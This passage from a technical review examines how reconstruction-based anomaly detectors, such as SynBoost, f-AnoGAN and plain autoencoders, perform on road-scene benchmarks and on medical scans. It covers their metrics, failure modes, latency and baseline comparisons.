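Void objects added 0.24 to AUPRC, more than anything else. Kong and Ramanan got most of OpenGAN's improvement from the same kind of Cityscapes pixels. The final averaging slightly lowered AUPRC but removed many false alarms at the threshold needed to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. For a safety monitor, having fewer false alarms at that threshold matters more than the small loss in AUPRC.

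### Fishyscapes

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, count an object as anomalous if it fits no Cityscapes class. Their benchmark has three sets of images:

- Static has 1,000 hidden test images, made by pasting objects such as cows, sofas and boats into Cityscapes scenes.
- Lost & Found has 275 hidden test photographs of real objects on real roads, selected from LostAndFound. The benchmark leaves out its children and bicycles.
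- Web uses pasted objects from recent internet images and changes every three months, so that nobody can tune a detector to them.

Researchers submit a program, which Blum and colleagues run on the hidden images. They rank detectors by AUPRC and report FPR95. They also measure ordinary segmentation accuracy, because retraining a network to detect anomalies can make it worse at labelling cars and roads. SynBoost avoids this problem by leaving the segmentation network unchanged.

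Di Biase and colleagues compared SynBoost with the entries on the benchmark in November 2020. They also submitted their own version of Lis and colleagues' method, with a stronger segmentation network and generator.

| Detector | Lost & Found AUPRC | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AUPRC | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.029 | 45% | 0.154 | 40% |
| Lis and colleagues, rebuilt | 0.057 | 48% | 0.296 | 27% |
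| SynBoost | 0.432 | 16% | 0.726 | 19% |
| Outlier Head | 0.309 | 22% | 0.840 | 10% |

The rebuilt version of Lis and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.93 on the original LostAndFound images but an AUPRC of 0.057 here. The two tests use different selections of images and labels, but much of the difference arises because anomalies are rare, which lowers AUPRC but not AUROC.

Outlier Head, which retrains the segmentation network with outlier images, beat SynBoost on objects pasted into images but not on real ones. Pasting may leave traces that a detector can use, so results on the real photographs better indicate performance in driving.

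### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues built their benchmark from real photographs because objects pasted into images don't represent what happens on roads. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images containing 26 types of anomalous object, which may appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of object, and only the road surface is evaluated. The test labels are private.

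Pixel measures favour large objects, so a detector that finds every pixel of a nearby cow and none of a distant tyre can still score well. Chan and colleagues therefore also score each connected region of anomalous pixels. They divide the overlap between the true and predicted regions by the area the two cover together. If an obstacle has 100 pixels and the detector flags 60 of them plus 20 pixels of road, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. They adjust this score to avoid penalizing one predicted region for covering two obstacles.

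An obstacle counts as found if this overlap exceeds a cutoff. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that lies on real obstacles does not exceed the same cutoff. The summary measure is

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

On RoadObstacle21, with a cutoff of 0.5, SynBoost found 203 of the 388 obstacles and raised 363 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.43. The table uses the average F1 over cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.75.

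| Detector (2021) | Anomaly AUPRC | Anomaly FPR95 | Anomaly F1 | Obstacle AUPRC | Obstacle FPR95 | Obstacle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.280 | 72.0% | 0.059 | 0.157 | 16.6% | 0.069 |
| Lis and colleagues | 0.523 | 25.9% | 0.129 | 0.372 | 4.7% | 0.095 |
| SynBoost | 0.564 | 61.9% | 0.115 | 0.703 | 3.1% | 0.404 |
| Maximized entropy | 0.855 | 15.0% | 0.345 | 0.851 | 0.8% | 0.542 |

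Both GAN methods clearly beat the class probabilities on AUPRC but scored lower than maximized entropy, which has no generator. Maximized entropy trains the segmentation network to give uncertain predictions on images of objects outside its classes, much like Lee and colleagues' penalty but with real outliers.

Obstacles make up only about 0.3% of the scored pixels in RoadObstacle21, so even with a false-positive rate of 3.1%, SynBoost would flag roughly ten road pixels for every obstacle pixel at the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels. The F1 values are also generous because, by default, the benchmark sets each detector's threshold using the correct labels, which a car doesn't have.

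### What newer detectors do instead

Detectors that repaint the scene soon fell behind. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) already named another detector, NFlowJS, as the best for camera images. More recent work has widened the gap, as a comparison in *OoDDINO* (2025), published in July 2025, shows on Fishyscapes:

| Detector | Year | Lost & Found AUPRC | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AUPRC | Static FPR95 |
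|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 2021 | 0.606 | 31.0% | 0.664 | 25.6% |
| RPL | 2023 | 0.706 | 2.5% | 0.925 | 0.9% |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 0.931 | 0.06% | 0.953 | 0.3% |

These scores are probably from the public validation images, because SynBoost's figures differ from its hidden-test results. On validation images, SynBoost's AUPRC on Lost & Found was 0.55 in Di Biase and colleagues' tests and 0.65 in Chan and colleagues' tests. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, but the gap between SynBoost and OoDDINO is too large to dismiss as variation between tests.

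OoDDINO is a multi-level framework that builds on RPL, and neither method regenerates the street image. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* that judging pixels one at a time causes uncertainty along the edges of objects and many false alarms. Their detector, Mask2Anomaly, instead classifies masks that each cover a region of the image.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (March 2026) combines Mask2Anomaly with features from models that relate images to text. It reports an AUPRC 0.064 higher than Mask2Anomaly's on RoadAnomaly21. It also lists an F1 of 0.698 for Mask2Anomaly on RoadObstacle21, where SynBoost had 0.404. If misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 of 0.70 would still mean missing 30% of the obstacles.

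*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) also uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its example images include results from RPL and two other recent detectors for comparison, but none from a detector that regenerates the scene.

Good results on these benchmarks show how a detector performs in only a narrow range of driving conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* criticizes the older test sets for relying on synthetic objects or on streets much like those in Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't certify a detector for use on the road because its images fall far short of covering every possible anomaly.

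### Strange objects that look familiar

A regenerated scene reveals an anomaly only if the wrong label produces a visibly wrong image. Lis and colleagues show animals labelled as people and a load of hay labelled as vegetation. Their detector missed both, and in the second case generated leaves look much like hay. They note that the car would still have some warning, because the label map contains an obstacle even if its label is wrong. That is a fair defence for collision avoidance, but a car that predicts an animal's movements as if it were a pedestrian may still react badly.

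If the label is correct, a good comparison network should find no discrepancy. For example, a person lying in the road and labelled "person" is regenerated as a person. This behaviour suits a monitor of labelling errors, but it prevents the detector from serving as a general obstacle alarm. Chan and colleagues removed people and bicycles from LostAndFound before using it to test such detectors.

### False alarms from poor painting

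The opposite mistake occurs when the generator redraws a correctly labelled object inaccurately. Lis and colleagues' detector flagged a correctly labelled fence that looked unlike those in the training data, and also a dark sky. The generator had learned how fences and skies usually look in Cityscapes, so it produced typical ones. The comparison network cannot always distinguish an unusual fence from a mislabelled object.

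Some apparent false alarms come from flaws in the test. For example, the same detector flagged a roadside rubbish container that nobody had labelled as an anomaly. But Lis and colleagues acknowledge that the detector also raised real false alarms, which would be distracting in a car.

Better networks reduce the problem. When Di Biase and colleagues replaced SynBoost's segmentation network and generator with faster, less accurate ones, AUPRC on the Lost & Found validation images fell from 0.551 to 0.360. The detector therefore depends on the segmentation network it is supposed to check, and if that network performs badly in unfamiliar surroundings, the generator also gets worse labels to work from.

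### Small objects and slow networks

To save memory and time, SynBoost's comparison network works on images reduced from 2,048 by 1,024 pixels to 512 by 256. A distant box that is 20 pixels wide and 12 high shrinks to 5 by 3, but a driver needs the warning while the box is still far away. Di Biase and colleagues report that SynBoost's common failures include objects that cover only a few pixels, objects that blend into the background, and scenes that aren't urban. Chan and colleagues found that every detector they tested had trouble with small objects.

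SynBoost took 1,514 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 21 metres in that time. The faster version took 175 milliseconds, during which the car would travel about 2.4 metres.

| Step | SynBoost | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1,256 ms | 47 ms |
| Painting | 192 ms | 62 ms |
| Feature difference | 13 ms | 13 ms |
| Comparison | 53 ms | 53 ms |

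The car has to run segmentation anyway, so the monitor itself adds 258 milliseconds in the full version and 128 in the faster one. Both times far exceed the 33 milliseconds between camera frames at 30 frames per second. Newer hardware would shorten them, but the faster version also had an FPR95 of 46% on the Lost & Found validation images, so Di Biase and colleagues' description of it as "ready for deployment in autonomous machines" is hard to accept. Speed remains a concern for detectors without a generator too, as the title of *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) indicates.

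A check that uses only the segmentation network's output needs much less computation. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) records the class probabilities of correctly labelled training pixels and computes their mean and spread for each class. In use, the monitor rejects a pixel if its probabilities are too far from those typical of its predicted class. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the probabilities vary together. Across three segmentation networks and four driving datasets, this greatly reduced labelling errors but left part of each image without a label.

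In Chan and colleagues' tests, a Mahalanobis score did poorly at finding strange objects. Its AUPRC on RoadAnomaly21 was 0.200, compared with 0.280 for the largest class probability. Henriksson and colleagues instead measured how many errors remain among the pixels that the monitor accepts. Most of those errors involve ordinary roads, cars and pavements, and a detector of lost cargo is not designed to catch them.

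## Why the score can be wrong

Most of the detectors described so far score an image by how badly a model rebuilds it. That works if the model rebuilds every ordinary image well and every unusual image badly, but training on ordinary images rewards the model only for rebuilding those images well. Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019) describe this problem geometrically in *Anomaly scores for generative models*. The score assumes that ordinary images lie on a surface within the space of all possible images and that anomalies lie off it, but a model can learn that surface only where it has training data.

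### Unusual images that the model rebuilds well

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that simple autoencoders can rebuild some anomalies perfectly, however far these are from the training data. The proof begins with a linear autoencoder, which only computes weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose every image has two pixels, and in the training images both pixels have the same brightness, between 0 and 1. The encoder can store their average, and the decoder can copy it to both pixels. An image of (0.4, 0.4) then comes back unchanged, while (0.9, 0.1) comes back as (0.5, 0.5) and gets a high score. But (50, 50) also comes back unchanged, so its error is zero even though it is far from every training image.

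Real pixel values have limits, and practical autoencoders are not linear. Most of them use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and such a network can behave linearly beyond its training data. Vernekar and colleagues' argument about overconfident classifiers relies on the same property. Functions that level off for large inputs reduce the problem far from the data, but Bouman and Heskes found that networks using them could still rebuild points between two clusters too well.

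An autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s reconstructed an image that resembled none of those digits with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a lowest training error of 1.61. A common explanation for such low errors on unfamiliar images is that a network with a long code learns to copy its input, but both of these networks compressed each 784-pixel image to a code of just two numbers, which is too short to copy it.

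The failure appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. It sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. A developer with only ordinary images can't tell whether a particular network has the problem. Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for images that cause the failure, so their results don't indicate how often a monitor would encounter one by chance. The motorcycle that GANomaly rebuilt in a Berkeley street scene is better evidence that the failure happens with natural images. Small, deliberate changes to an image can also shift its score.

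The simplest remedy is a shorter code, which leaves less room for unusual content. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MedIAnomaly*, a comparison of thirty detectors on seven medical datasets. Cutting a plain autoencoder's code from 128 numbers to 4 raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.729 on a set of chest X-rays and from 0.760 to 0.833 for glaucoma in retinal photographs. On brain tumour images, the same cut lowered AUROC from 0.865 to 0.708, and the best length was 32. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to healthy brain scans, which vary more and so need a longer code. They also note that developers still choose the best length using test results, which requires examples of anomalies.

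### Ordinary detail that the model rebuilds badly

A model with limited capacity loses fine detail first, so its largest errors on healthy tissue are at edges. In *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020) trimmed a thin rim from the brain in every error map before scoring it, because the brain's outline and folds, which differ greatly between people, left prominent errors. Trimming removes those false alarms, but also any lesion in the rim.

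Adversarial training makes the rebuilt image sharper but does not always reduce the error. Suppose a scan contains a line one pixel wide, with a brightness of 0.8 on a background of 0.2. A blurry model spreads the line over three pixels of 0.4 each, for a total squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.24. A sharper model draws a perfect line one pixel too far to the left. Its image is wrong by 0.6 both where the line should be and where it was drawn, so the total is 0.72, even though the discriminator rates this image higher because it looks real.

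*CVAD* (Guo, Gichoya and colleagues, 2021) warns of this effect and therefore trains an autoencoder first and a discriminator afterwards, rather than against each other. On chest X-rays, its detector had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.576 for GANomaly. But that gap is weak evidence against adversarial training, because a plain autoencoder without a discriminator scored only 0.566.

The usual score also makes no allowance for images that are simply harder to rebuild. *ARES* (2022) explains this with a formula. If R is the sum of squared errors over d pixels, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of one, then the improbability of those errors is

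−log P = (d/2) log 2π + R/2

The first term is the same for every image, so ranking images by R ranks them by improbability under this assumption. But the assumption gives every image the same expected error. If healthy brains with many folds typically have an R of 40 and smoother ones an R of 20, a smooth brain with a lesion and an R of 35 is far more surprising than a folded brain with an R of 40, yet it is ranked as less anomalous.

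### A faint lesion and a bright edge

Pixel differences measure changes in brightness, and a medically important change may barely affect brightness. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels and has a brightness of 0.50, while the surrounding tissue has a brightness of 0.45. Even if the model removes the lesion perfectly, each of those pixels has an error of only 0.05. If the model also misplaces a 40-pixel boundary between tissue at 0.2 and fluid at 0.8 by one pixel elsewhere in the scan, each of those 40 pixels has an error of 0.6.

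The absolute errors add up to 5 for the lesion and 24 for the boundary. Squaring each pixel's error before adding, as f-AnoGAN does, gives 0.25 and 14.4. Any threshold low enough to flag the lesion's pixels also flags the healthy boundary.

In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They used 800 brain scans of healthy young adults, with brightness from 0 to 1, averaging about 0.45 within the brain. In each test image they placed a disc of uniform brightness with a 20-pixel radius. They then simulated a model that removes the disc completely but slightly blurs the brain, and computed AUPRC over the pixels.

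Even slight blurring greatly reduced AUPRC for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, the range of most healthy brain tissue. Brighter discs remained easier to find because few healthy pixels exceed 0.6. Texture made almost no difference. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc, which destroys all anatomy there, gave nearly the same result as using a uniform disc of average brightness.

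Meissen and colleagues then replaced the simulated blur with trained autoencoders. When the models received the healthy image, with no disc to reproduce, those with longer codes did slightly better because they rebuilt the brain more accurately. When they received the image with the disc, as they would in use, the standard autoencoders with longer codes did worse. The most accurate model's performance fell the most, because it rebuilt the disc too. The discs were artificial, and real disease can also change the size or shape of a structure. But the experiment separates two errors that a benchmark normally combines, rebuilding healthy tissue poorly and reproducing the anomaly, and shows that reducing one can increase the other.

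This also casts doubt on some good results for brain scans. Many lesions look bright on FLAIR, a type of magnetic resonance scan that darkens fluid. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) showed that marking the brightest pixels outlined anomalies better than several trained detectors. Cai and colleagues confirmed this on BraTS2021, a set of brain tumour scans. Brightness alone reached a Dice score of 0.587, compared with 0.392 for a plain autoencoder and 0.285 for f-AnoGAN, with each method's threshold set to its best value on the test images. On chest X-rays, brightness alone was slightly worse than guessing.

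To detect multiple sclerosis lesions, Baur and colleagues kept only the errors where the scan was brighter than the rebuilt image, because these lesions are known to be bright on FLAIR. This suits a detector for one disease, but it would hide any anomaly that is darker than the rebuilt image.

### Ordinary images that the generator leaves out

In mode collapse, a GAN's generator produces only some of the kinds of image in its training set, and the discriminator can't easily correct this. Suppose 2% of healthy retinas have a harmless fold and the generator never produces one. The discriminator learns that folded retinas are always real, but the generator's loss is an average over only the images it produces. Since none of those has a fold, the loss contains no direct signal to produce folded retinas. An autoencoder's loss, however, covers every training image, including the 2% with folds.

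If a GAN's generator rebuilds a folded retina as a flat one, the detector flags the fold as an anomaly. Among 1,000 healthy people, this could cause 20 false alarms. The overall false positive rate would rise by only two percentage points, but the same 20 people would trigger an alarm at every visit.

Looking at generated images does not reveal which kinds of healthy image the generator fails to produce. The two experts who couldn't distinguish f-AnoGAN's retinas from real ones would have been just as convinced by a generator that produced only flat retinas, if those looked realistic. A better check is to score healthy images held out from training and compare the false positive rate between groups, such as age groups or known anatomical variants.

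Baur and colleagues trained their two GAN-based detectors with the Wasserstein loss to avoid mode collapse, which is a sensible precaution. Guo and colleagues list limited variety as a continuing difficulty for GANs, especially with large images. Neither point shows how many false alarms mode collapse causes.

### New scanners, cameras and weather

A change in how images are recorded can alter every pixel at once and raise the score more than a lesion does. Suppose a model rebuilds healthy scans from one hospital perfectly, and a second hospital's scanner makes every pixel brighter by 0.05. If the model still rebuilds the old brightness, every healthy scan from the second hospital has an average error of 0.05. A lesion that covers 1% of an image and differs from healthy tissue by 0.4 adds only 0.004, less than a twelfth as much.

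Baur and colleagues divide the brightness of each scan by its own 98th percentile. This exactly cancels the change if a scanner doubles every value, but it can't cancel a change in noise, sharpness or the contrast between two tissues. To test whether detectors still work on scans from other equipment, they trained on scans from one Philips machine and included test scans from a Siemens machine in Ljubljana and from another Philips dataset with a different brightness distribution. The other Philips dataset covers only five patients, and both datasets differ from the training data in more than the scanner, so a lower score on them could have several causes.

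An example from Cai and colleagues suggests that a model can easily score images by how they were recorded rather than by their medical content. In one widely used split of Hyper-Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, the normal images have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal ones have a black thumbnail or none. A plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.995 on this split. The thumbnail would be enough to separate most of the images without any medical information, though it may not explain the whole result, because the polyps are also large and clearly bounded.

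Night and rain affect driving images the way a new scanner affects medical ones. For example, Lis and colleagues' detector flagged a dark sky as an anomaly. Training on more cameras and more weather could reduce these errors, but a model that can rebuild a wider range of ordinary scenes may also rebuild more of the anomalies.

### Four remedies on the same scans

Researchers have proposed many changes to the model or the score. Cai and colleagues compared many of them, including memory modules, perceptual distance, uncertainty weighting and denoising, with a plain autoencoder.

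A memory module stores typical codes from ordinary images during training. It then replaces a new image's code with a mixture of the stored ones, so the decoder should receive only ordinary content.

A perceptual distance compares features instead of pixels. A network trained on everyday photographs processes both the original and the rebuilt image, and the score is the difference between its internal values for the two. Moving an edge by one pixel changes these values much less than it changes the pixels.

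Uncertainty weighting divides each error by the error that the model expects at that pixel. The network outputs a typical error σ for each pixel along with the rebuilt value x̂, and training lowers

(x − x̂)² / σ² + log σ²

The second term penalizes a large σ, because otherwise the network could lower its loss by raising σ everywhere. The score uses only the first term. In the earlier example, σ might be 0.5 along the boundary and 0.02 in the smooth tissue. The misplaced edge then scores 0.36/0.25 ≈ 1.4 per pixel and the faint lesion 0.0025/0.0004 ≈ 6.3, so the lesion ranks higher. A lesion on the boundary would also have its squared error divided by 0.25.

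Collin and De Vleeschouwer used denoising as the training task, with artificial stains as the noise. The version in this comparison uses coarse, blotchy noise and a network with skip connections.

The table gives AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

| Images | Plain autoencoder | Memory module | Perceptual distance | Uncertainty weighting | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.861 |
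| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.686 |
| Brain tumours | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.832 |
| Glaucoma | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.716 |
| Skin lesions | 0.745 | 0.691 | 0.684 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Tumour tissue under a microscope | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.761 | 0.606 | 0.654 |
| Brain tumours (BraTS2021) | 0.826 | 0.639 | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.859 |

Cai and colleagues examined the codes to explain why the memory module didn't work as intended. The codes of healthy and diseased images overlapped so much that a separate classifier couldn't tell them apart, so a combination of healthy codes can represent a diseased image nearly as well as its own code does.

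Perceptual distance helped on six of the seven sets, often by a large margin. Its rebuilt images look badly distorted, which matters little if the score isn't based on pixel differences. However, its error maps are coarse, and even healthy areas score well above zero, so a radiologist can't easily judge what a given value means. Structural similarity, another alternative to pixel differences, raised AUROC on the RSNA X-rays to 0.809 but lowered it on glaucoma to 0.676.

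Comparing features can also cause false alarms. In *CFR-Net*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) study detectors that compare a fixed network trained on everyday photographs with a second network trained on healthy scans. The two networks may represent the same healthy tissue differently, and the detector then measures a large difference where there is no disease. *CFR-Net* passes both networks' features through one shared module and trains the decoded features from each network to match the other network's original features. The paper reports competitive results for classifying images and strong results for locating anomalies on six medical benchmarks.

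Uncertainty weighting gave large gains on both sets of chest X-rays, but on glaucoma and BraTS2021 its effect was within the variation between runs. Of the three more successful remedies, denoising was the least consistent at ranking images but by far the best at outlining tumours in BraTS2021, with a Dice score of 0.711. None of the other detectors trained for the comparison beat the 0.587 from brightness alone. The denoising network also had a different architecture and received larger images, so its advantage may not come entirely from the training task.

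None of the four remedies beat the plain autoencoder on skin lesions. The anomalies in that dataset are different kinds of lesion, whereas pneumonia adds something to an otherwise ordinary chest X-ray. A developer who chose a remedy based on the X-ray results would have made a skin lesion detector worse.

### Whether a model can rebuild only ordinary images

In principle, a program could reproduce only ordinary images by storing every possible one, returning the input if it is on the list, and returning a blank image otherwise. But writing that list would require solving the detection problem first.

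A trained model has to reconstruct ordinary images that were not in its training set, so it has to extrapolate somewhat. Bouman and Heskes found both useful and harmful extrapolation in an autoencoder for 0s and 1s. Its error was low in some regions with few training images nearby. The autoencoder correctly accepted one of these regions, which corresponded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, but it also mistakenly accepted one that held a mixture of 0 and 1. The training images alone don't determine which of these regions a model should accept.

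The evidence from scans shows little connection between how faithfully a model rebuilds images and how well it detects anomalies. Cai and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step. With ordinary random noise, it produced the most faithful images on all seven datasets but had the worst overall detection, because the noise didn't destroy the lesions and the model restored them along with everything else. Microscope images were an exception. Tumour cells differ from healthy ones in fine details of shape, and the three best detectors on these images, excluding those that used features from everyday photographs, all rebuilt images accurately.

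Some designs do rebuild healthy areas well and lesions badly. One diffusion model marks suspicious-looking regions and then redraws them from their surroundings. Its Dice score on BraTS2021 was 0.580, compared with 0.181 for the version with ordinary noise. Switching that version to noise with larger blotches, with no other change, raised its score to 0.515.

These successes depend on the added noise resembling the anomaly. Blotchy noise looks like a tumour, but both diffusion models that did well on brain tumours did worse than a plain autoencoder on glaucoma and skin lesions. Choosing suitable noise therefore takes some knowledge of what the anomaly will look like, which the designer of a monitor for unforeseen objects doesn't have.

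## Results on medical images

Most experiments with these detectors on medical images have tested how well they find disease, and a few have tested how well they reject scans of the wrong kind.

### Brain lesions under equal conditions

Detectors from separate papers usually differ in network size, image resolution and test patients, so their scores are hard to compare. Baur and colleagues removed most of these differences in their comparative study of brain scans by using the same encoder-decoder layout for all the models, reducing every slice to 128 by 128 pixels, and training on scans of 110 healthy people from a single machine.

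The test patients from that machine were 45 people with multiple sclerosis (MS) and a group with brain tumours. The two outside datasets, MSLUB (30 patients from Ljubljana) and MSSEG2015 (five), also covered MS. The scores are for single voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan volume.

| Detector | Main MS set, AUROC | Main MS set, AUPRC | MSLUB, AUROC | MSLUB, AUPRC | Tumours, AUPRC | MSSEG2015, AUPRC |
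|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.918 | 0.271 | 0.794 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.080 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.945 | 0.399 | 0.827 | 0.234 | 0.272 | 0.139 |
| AnoVAEGAN | 0.947 | 0.376 | 0.823 | 0.193 | 0.334 | 0.135 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.957 | 0.448 | 0.856 | 0.221 | 0.349 | 0.255 |
| VAE with restoration | 0.946 | 0.454 | 0.839 | 0.275 | 0.441 | 0.202 |

Like AnoGAN, the last detector uses a search. It starts from the patient's own slice and alters the slice in 500 steps, each of which lowers the VAE's loss. The anomaly score is the difference between the original slice and the altered one.

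Baur and colleagues warn that AUROC is too optimistic for brain lesions because they fill so little of the brain, so even a score of 0.957 overstates how well a detector performs. AUROC can also rank the wrong detector first. The highest AUROC on the main MS set, 0.963, came from a detector that scores voxels by the gradient of its loss, and its AUPRC was only 0.294.

f-AnoGAN had a higher AUPRC than the VAE on three of the four sets and a slightly lower one on MSLUB. Network size can't explain much of this, because the two share a layout. But adversarial training alone doesn't explain it either, since AnoVAEGAN adds a discriminator to a VAE and did worse than the VAE on all three MS sets. Baur and colleagues observed that AnoVAEGAN's rebuilt slices were the sharpest of all but often showed anatomy that differed from the patient's. They give no spread between training runs for AUPRC, so a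 gap as small as the 0.049 on the main MS set could partly be luck.

The two GAN-based detectors mostly kept improving as the training set grew from a tenth of the healthy subjects to all 110. More healthy scans might therefore raise their scores further.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A hospital has to choose its detection threshold before the patient arrives. Baur and colleagues chose theirs using three MS patients excluded from the test set. They also determined the best possible threshold for each test set, which a hospital could not know in advance.

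| Detector | Main MS set, best Dice | Main MS set, fixed threshold | MSLUB, best Dice | MSLUB, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.469 | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.205 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.489 | 0.417 | 0.283 | 0.189 |

The drop comes partly from the threshold and partly from how the two Dice scores are averaged. The best Dice pools the voxels of all patients, while the fixed-threshold Dice averages the patients' individual scores. Suppose the detector uses the same threshold for two patients. The first has 1,000 lesion voxels, and the detector flags 1,000 voxels, 800 of them correctly. The second has 20 lesion voxels, and the detector flags 20 voxels, none of them correctly. Pooling gives a Dice score of 1,600/2,040, or 0.78, but the average of the two patients' scores (0.8 and 0) is 0.40.

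The average over patients is closer to what a clinic would experience. On MSLUB, the standard deviation of f-AnoGAN's score between patients was 0.192, slightly more than the average. Because scores can't go below zero, this spread suggests that the outlines were nearly useless for many patients and fairly good for a few.

The new scanner is only one possible cause of the lower scores on MSLUB, since the lesions also differ in number and size, and contrast was better in the main set. In Baur and colleagues' results, f-AnoGAN's average error on healthy voxels was about twice as high on MSLUB as on the main set, and 17 times as high on MSSEG2015. This doesn't fit their conclusion that the models rebuilt healthy tissue about equally well on all three MS sets. Despite its high error on MSSEG2015, f-AnoGAN had the best AUPRC of any model on that set.

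### AnoVAEGAN's earlier measurements

AnoVAEGAN had looked better in 2018, when Baur and colleagues introduced it. They tested it on scans of 49 MS patients, taken with the same scanner model as in the later study. The table gives the average Dice score and the time to reconstruct one slice.

| Model | Dice | Seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, code of 512 numbers | 0.128 | 0.013 |
| Autoencoder, 16-by-16 grid code | 0.586 | 0.012 |
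| Same, with a discriminator | 0.526 | 0.014 |
| VAE, 16-by-16 grid code | 0.592 | 0.013 |
| Same, with a discriminator (AnoVAEGAN) | 0.605 | 0.015 |
| AnoGAN | 0.375 | 19.9 |

Adding the discriminator lowered the plain autoencoder's score by 0.059. It raised the VAE's score slightly, but this gain is not evidence for adversarial training, because scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The grid code made a far larger difference than the discriminator.

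AnoGAN's low score partly reflects training problems. Its images looked realistic after 82 passes through the training data, but further training made them unrealistic, so Baur and colleagues used the version from the 82nd pass. AnoGAN's search took 100 steps and about 20 seconds per slice, or more than six minutes for the 20 slices they used from each patient. AnoVAEGAN and the models without a discriminator were almost 1,300 times faster because they use an encoder.

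In the later comparison, AnoVAEGAN's Dice score on the main MS set was 0.371 at the fixed threshold and 0.450 at the best threshold. The earlier test was easier in some ways because it used only slices from around the middle of the brain, at twice the resolution, and a threshold chosen after looking at errors from diseased brains. The later version of AnoVAEGAN also encoded images as a list of 128 numbers instead of a grid.

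The grid code had raised Dice from 0.128 to 0.586 in the group's earlier study, but it did not help in the later one. On the main MS set, a plain autoencoder with a grid code had an AUPRC of 0.130, compared with 0.271 for one with a code of 128 numbers. According to Baur and colleagues, the grid models reconstructed the lesions along with everything else at the lower resolution.

### A plain autoencoder that beat the published GANs

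Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with baselines, the simple methods a new detector has to beat. They used OCT2017, a set of retinal scans in which each abnormal image shows one of three diseases. Published AUROCs on it were 0.830 for a plain autoencoder, 0.851 for f-AnoGAN and 0.905 for GANomaly. Their own plain autoencoder, which shrinks each scan to 64 by 64 pixels and compresses it to 16 numbers, reached 0.964.

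In the published comparison, GANomaly appeared to improve on the autoencoder by 0.075, but a better autoencoder improved on the published one by 0.134. The GAN's apparent benefit was therefore smaller than the gain from setting up the baseline well. A weak baseline may also explain AnoGAN's lead over an adversarial autoencoder on retinal patches.

This doesn't prove that plain autoencoders are better than GANs. The published figures for f-AnoGAN and GANomaly came from other researchers, who ran the two models as comparisons and may have set them up poorly too.

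OCT2017 is also too easy to be a good test. Its diseases visibly distort the texture and shape of the retinal layers, while healthy retinas look simple and alike. Cai and colleagues consider the dataset unsuitable for evaluating detectors. A basic method already scores 0.964, which leaves little room for improvement, and a high score gives little reason to expect that a detector will find subtle disease.

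### Results across many datasets

Cai and colleagues therefore ran their comparison on seven other datasets. The table gives AUROC for whole images, averaged over three training runs.

| Images | Plain autoencoder | f-AnoGAN | GANomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.675 | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.564 | 0.747 | 0.629 |
| Brain tumours | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.896 |
| Glaucoma | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.744 |
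| Skin lesions | 0.745 | 0.739 | 0.634 |
| Tumour tissue under a microscope | 0.368 | 0.425 | 0.502 |
| Brain tumours (BraTS2021) | 0.826 | 0.851 | 0.599 |

f-AnoGAN clearly beat the plain autoencoder on chest X-rays and stayed close to it on most of the other sets. Its average was 0.746, compared with 0.690 for the autoencoder. GANomaly averaged 0.686, and its two results on brain tumours, 0.896 and 0.599, show how little one dataset can tell a developer about another of the same disease. f-AnoGAN also used a network with twelve times as many parameters as the autoencoder, so its lead may not come from adversarial training.

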